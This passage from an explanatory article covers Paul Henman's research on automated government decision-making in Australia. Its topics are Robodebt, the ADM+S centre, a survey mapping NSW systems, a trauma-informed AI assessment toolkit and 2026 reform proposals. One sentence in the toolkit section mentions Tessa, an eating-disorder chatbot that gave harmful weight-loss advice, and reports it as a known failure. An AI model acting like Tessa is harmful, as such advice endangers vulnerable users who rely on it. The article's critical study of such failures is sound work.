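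Even so, automation made the harm much larger. Officers checking each case by hand could not have raised debts nearly as fast, and some would have noticed that the sums were wrong.

The Commission recommended remedies close to those Henman had proposed. In 2017 he had proposed that agencies publish documentation of an algorithm's purpose, assumptions and data, or at least give outsiders access to code with explanatory comments. The Commission recommended that departments make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, explain in plain language how automated decisions work, and give people a clear path to review. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. Henman had also criticised the pursuit of debts that people were disputing, and the Commission recommended that Services Australia generally stop this.

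### Responsibility and fairness in government AI

Averaging can be checked by hand, but *Improving public services using artificial intelligence* (2020) considered systems that are harder to inspect. In a passage quoted by the University of Queensland, Henman wrote that governments have built up elaborate law to keep officials' decisions accountable, transparent and open to appeal, and that this law does not always transfer easily to decisions by AI. If a system makes an error, according to Henman, the responsibility might lie with its creators, its coders, the managers who chose to use it or the machine itself. He expected the problem to grow as agencies bought more "off the shelf" products from outside companies.

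Robodebt suggests that managers and ministers belong near the top of that list, whoever writes the code, because they decide what a system is for and can switch it off.

*Just AI* (2024), Henman's chapter for the Adler volume, proposes in its subtitle to draw on socio-legal studies of fairness, the tradition behind his and Adler's survey of procedural justice. In this tradition, fairness requires more than passing the statistical tests that computer scientists often use, which compare a system's error rates between groups. For example, Robodebt would have been no fairer if it had raised false debts against men and women at the same rate.

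## Work at the centre for automated decision-making since 2020

Since 2020 Henman has done much of his research through ADM+S, which brings together researchers in the humanities, social sciences and computing from several Australian universities. The federal education minister, Dan Tehan, announced the centre in October 2019. The University of New South Wales put its budget at A$71.1 million. The federal government promised A$31.8 million of that over seven years, and universities and partners such as Google Australia and Volvo promised the rest in cash and in kind. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre, and ADM+S lists Julian Thomas as its director.

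### Henman's roles

The centre organises its work by sector (news and media, transport, health, and social services) and by approach, with research programmes on people, data, machines and institutions. The University of Queensland's *ARC CoE for Automated Decision-Making and Society* describes Henman as co-lead of the social services focus area and of the machines programme.

As a chief investigator, he helps lead the ARC-funded research. He also leads the centre's UQ node, a group in the School of Social Science that studies automation in child protection, income support, criminal justice and disability services.

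The machines programme is more technical. ADM+S's page *Automated informality* describes several of the centre's projects, including an attempt to remove toxic output from language models and a study of how to explain the answers of models that are hard to inspect. Henman is an investigator on the study. He also works on a project about who is responsible when people and machines make decisions together. Its researchers warn that a "human in the loop" sometimes only rubber-stamps the computer's decision. Henman had made a similar observation in 2019, that staff often defer to computers.

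According to his University of Queensland profile, the newest account of his position, Henman is still Professor of Digital Sociology and Social Policy, a chief investigator at ADM+S and lead of its social services area. The profile is undated but lists works from 2026. He is not taking new research students, though he is supervising theses on AI in regulatory agencies, generative AI in social service organisations and Indonesia's pension system. His book with John Halligan is not among the works listed for 2025 or 2026, so it has probably not come out.

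The University of Queensland lists two end dates for the centre's grant. Henman's school profile lists 2027, which fits the original seven years. His main profile and the university's page about the grant, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, both list 2028, which is more likely to be current. The grant page names only Nicholas Carah, a professor of communication, as the university's expert on the project, with no explanation for Henman's absence. Henman's own profile still lists the grant under current funding.

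### Mapping automation in New South Wales

In 2023 Henman joined a team led by Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney that tried to find out where public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales were using automated decision-making. The state's Ombudsman commissioned and funded the research because agencies had no specific duty to report their systems. The Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) describes the research as the first comprehensive attempt to identify these systems in the state and, as far as the office knew, in Australia.

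In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) used a broad definition that included any system that wholly or partly automated an administrative decision affecting people, even if it only gathered facts or made a recommendation to an official. They excluded clinical decisions in health care. They surveyed public servants about systems that were in use, on trial, planned for the next three years or discontinued in the previous three. They also searched websites, annual reports and procurement records, and interviewed public servants for a small set of case studies.

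| Survey to October 2023 | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 206 | 128 |
| Replied | 77 (37%) | 35 (27%) |
| Reported using or planning ADM | 46 | 14 |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |
| Planned, in development or on trial | About a third | 23 |

At state level the most common technology was structured decision-making, in which software takes an official through fixed steps. It appeared in 45 of the 99 systems that agencies classified by technology. Corrective Services, for example, used a partly automated decision tree to classify prisoners and planned to add predictions. Councils more often fully automated simple, repetitive tasks, and several used cameras to look for damaged roads or count people.

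Agencies were keen on AI, but they relied more on simpler automation and data-matching. This matters for regulation because, as the NSW Ombudsman pointed out, many of the agencies' systems did not use AI and so fell outside the state's framework for checking AI projects.

One of the case studies shows how a simple system can fail. The state registered births automatically if the details parents entered matched hospital records. The law forbids obscene or offensive names, but the designers had not expected parents to choose one. A journalist managed to register the name "Methamphetamine Rules", which a clerk would probably have rejected.

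A second, more detailed survey, which drew 26 responses, found that agencies had taken legal advice at the design stage for fewer than half of the systems. The sample is small, but this problem is more serious because Robodebt had shown the harm a department can cause by automating something the law does not allow.

The voluntary survey also missed at least 62 state systems, nearly a third of those later listed. After the researchers had finished, the NSW Ombudsman sent each department the list of systems reported from its area and asked for corrections. This time every department answered, and the state list grew from 136 systems to 198. The Ombudsman did not repeat the exercise with councils, where the gap may be larger. Weatherall and colleagues searched public documents and found 150 possible systems at 67 councils, including some at rural councils, none of which had named a system in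 the survey. Those documents could be out of date, though, or describe plans that were never carried out.

Some gaps came from disagreement about terminology. Many public servants objected to the label ADM and preferred terms such as "workflow system", and some thought a system counted as ADM only if it replaced a person. Few departments had anyone who knew about all their systems. A few officials told the Ombudsman informally that they were reluctant to share details in case people called for a system to be switched off.

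Nobody independently checked the answers, and listing a system does not mean it is lawful or accurate. Weatherall and colleagues called their work "a mapping, not a counting", and both they and the Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would not be enough for a public register.

Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino presented the findings to a state parliamentary inquiry into AI on 8 March 2024, the date of the Ombudsman's report (Nickels, 2024).

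### The trauma-informed toolkit

Henman has also worked on a tool for organisations that want to check their own systems. It borrows from "trauma-informed" practice in social services, in which staff assume that many clients have experienced abuse, violence or other traumatic events and try not to add to the harm. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025), which Henman co-wrote, reports that between 57% and 75% of Australians experience at least one traumatic event.

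Henman built the first version of the toolkit with Suvradip Maitra, a lawyer who studies the ethics of AI; Lyndal Sleep, who researches domestic violence; and Suzanna Fay, a criminologist. The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab in the United States funded it. The report *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2024) presented the toolkit as an alternative to the usual risk assessments and audits, and as a way for an organisation to reflect on its service.

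The toolkit has five principles. A housing charity that wanted a chatbot to take people's first requests for help, for example, would ask whether clients could talk to a person instead ("empowerment and choice"), whether clients had helped to design the chatbot ("collaboration"), and whether they knew they were dealing with software ("trust and transparency"). "Safety" covers emotional and psychological wellbeing as well as physical harm. "Intersectionality" means considering how different parts of a person's identity together affect their experience of trauma, so the charity might think about how the chatbot would treat a disabled woman who has recently arrived in Australia.

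Nickels (2024) reports in *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems* that the 2024 version turned these principles into 100 questions. Sleep's slides, *Introducing a trauma informed assessment tool for evaluators of AI*, describe a tool with three parts: a short assessment of ten questions, an assessment organised by area of service and another organised by type of technology.

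Awais Hameed Khan, a research fellow at UQ, then joined the team, along with the researcher Angela Elvery and the software developer Dan Tran, to turn the report into an online tool for organisations. The University of Queensland's flyer *Trauma Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* (February 2026) describes how it works. An organisation picks a service that uses or might use automation. The people involved discuss how the system affects clients, then write a plan to improve the service. In the housing example, they might decide to add a button that reaches a caseworker and to try the chatbot with a few clients before launching it. An organisation can do this alone or with the researchers' help.

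Henman, Fay and colleagues date their online *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* to 2025, but Henman's university profile lists it under 2026, next to a new "design game" based on it. *Paper, pixels, and play*, a June 2026 conference paper, describes how the team adapted the toolkit into paper, digital and game formats.

No published evaluation shows that the toolkit prevents harm. Nickels reported that the researchers had "successfully piloted" it, but the three cases named were Robodebt, a child-protection screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and Tessa, an American chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave harmful weight-loss advice. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong in each case. The pilot suggests that the toolkit's questions fit known problems, but it doesn't show that an organisation would have spotted those problems in advance.

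*Paper, pixels, and play* reports how each format affects participation and discussion. In February 2026 the team was still looking for organisations to try the toolkit, and NTCOSS's *Do No Harm* (2026) advertised a demonstration that month for staff of Queensland community services. A proper test of the toolkit would compare complaints or wrong decisions at services that used it with those at similar services that did not.

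The toolkit also depends on an organisation wanting to find problems. This is a reasonable assumption for a charity that is buying a chatbot and doesn't know the risks, but it would have been a poor one for Robodebt, where officials hid the lack of a legal basis.

### Reading the "brick"

The other tool is for people in disputes with government. When Centrelink raises a debt or refuses a payment, the claimant may go to a welfare rights lawyer, who often requests the person's file under freedom of information law. According to ADM+S, Centrelink replies with a PDF of hundreds of pages that lawyers call "the brick". It contains case notes and screenshots from Centrelink's computers, full of internal acronyms. The lawyer has to work out from this what Centrelink decided, when and why, which leaves less time to talk to the client or prepare the argument.

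Henman leads a project to design software that extracts the relevant information from these files. His team is working on the design with welfare rights lawyers and other advocates, and the project's partners include Economic Justice Australia and the Welfare Rights Centre. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, is also listed as a partner. This is slightly surprising, since the researchers say they aim to make sense of government decisions from outside government, which they call "controlled activism".

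*Human Centred AI Research at UQ*, a University of Queensland notice for a panel discussion that included Henman and Khan, mentions a "Mortar tool to support legal understanding and advocacy". This is almost certainly the same software, given what lawyers call the files.

The project responds to a problem Henman had described in Robodebt, where claimants had to disprove debts without seeing how Centrelink had calculated them. But the tool can't recover a reason that Centrelink never recorded, and a lawyer who trusts it too much could miss a page it skipped. The team plans to evaluate how the tool affects lawyers' work, but has not yet published evidence that it saves time or helps them win cases. One of Henman's master's students is studying how welfare advocates use this kind of tool.

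### Advice to governments and the proposals of 2026

Henman has signed several submissions to government since 2023, mostly with colleagues. He was listed first among the 12 authors on the centre's submission to the Robodebt inquiry, and was one of 28 who signed its reply to a federal discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. Because so many people signed these documents, they are better evidence of the centre's position than of his own. He alone signed a 2024 submission to a parliamentary inquiry into digital technology at work, in which he looked beyond current worries about AI to how technology changes organisations in general.

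In a joint submission in 2024, ADM+S told a parliamentary committee that the public sector should set an example of safe and responsible AI and use it for public goals such as access and inclusion. In 2025 Henman and six colleagues made a submission to the federal Attorney-General's Department's consultation on reforming the law on ADM. They asked for a framework that went further than existing administrative law, included prevention and enforcement, and also covered systems that do not use AI. The New South Wales mapping supports this last request, since many of the systems there used simpler technology.

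The same year, Henman published his own analysis of the Queensland government's framework for assessing the risks of AI. He and his colleagues had offered their toolkit as an alternative to frameworks of this kind.

The federal government has moved slowly. The Attorney-General's Department's online consultation form, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, had nine questions on transparency and safeguards. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General was leading the government's move towards regulation.

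On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill without waiting for the government to act. Wright (2026) reported in *No more Robodebt* that the bill would apply as automation spread through aged care, disability support and other federal services. Agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decision-making, and people would have a right to a quick review. For high-risk decisions, an official would have to oversee the system and be able to override it.

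Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) gives aged care as the main reason for acting now. By her account, an algorithm decided older people's funding for most of a year, and staff could not override it even when it was wrong. The government later allowed corrections, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect". She also cited a survey of people in her own electorate, in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. This is weak evidence of what Australians in general think.

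The bill has much in common with what Henman and his colleagues have asked for. It covers ADM in general instead of only AI, and its right to review resembles the protections he proposed to the United Nations in 2019. But Chaney credits the Royal Commission, legal experts, advocates and her constituents, and does not mention Henman or ADM+S. Many people drew similar lessons from Robodebt, so the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced her.

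The power to override will also achieve little unless officials have the time and information to reach their own view.

OPAX's tracking page for the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day it was introduced. An independent's bill needs support from other members to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

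Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported on 20 October that some of the most severe automated penalties in the welfare system would resume the following week. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to apply social security policy correctly. The employment department said it was making the necessary changes to the software and improving staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the department had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.
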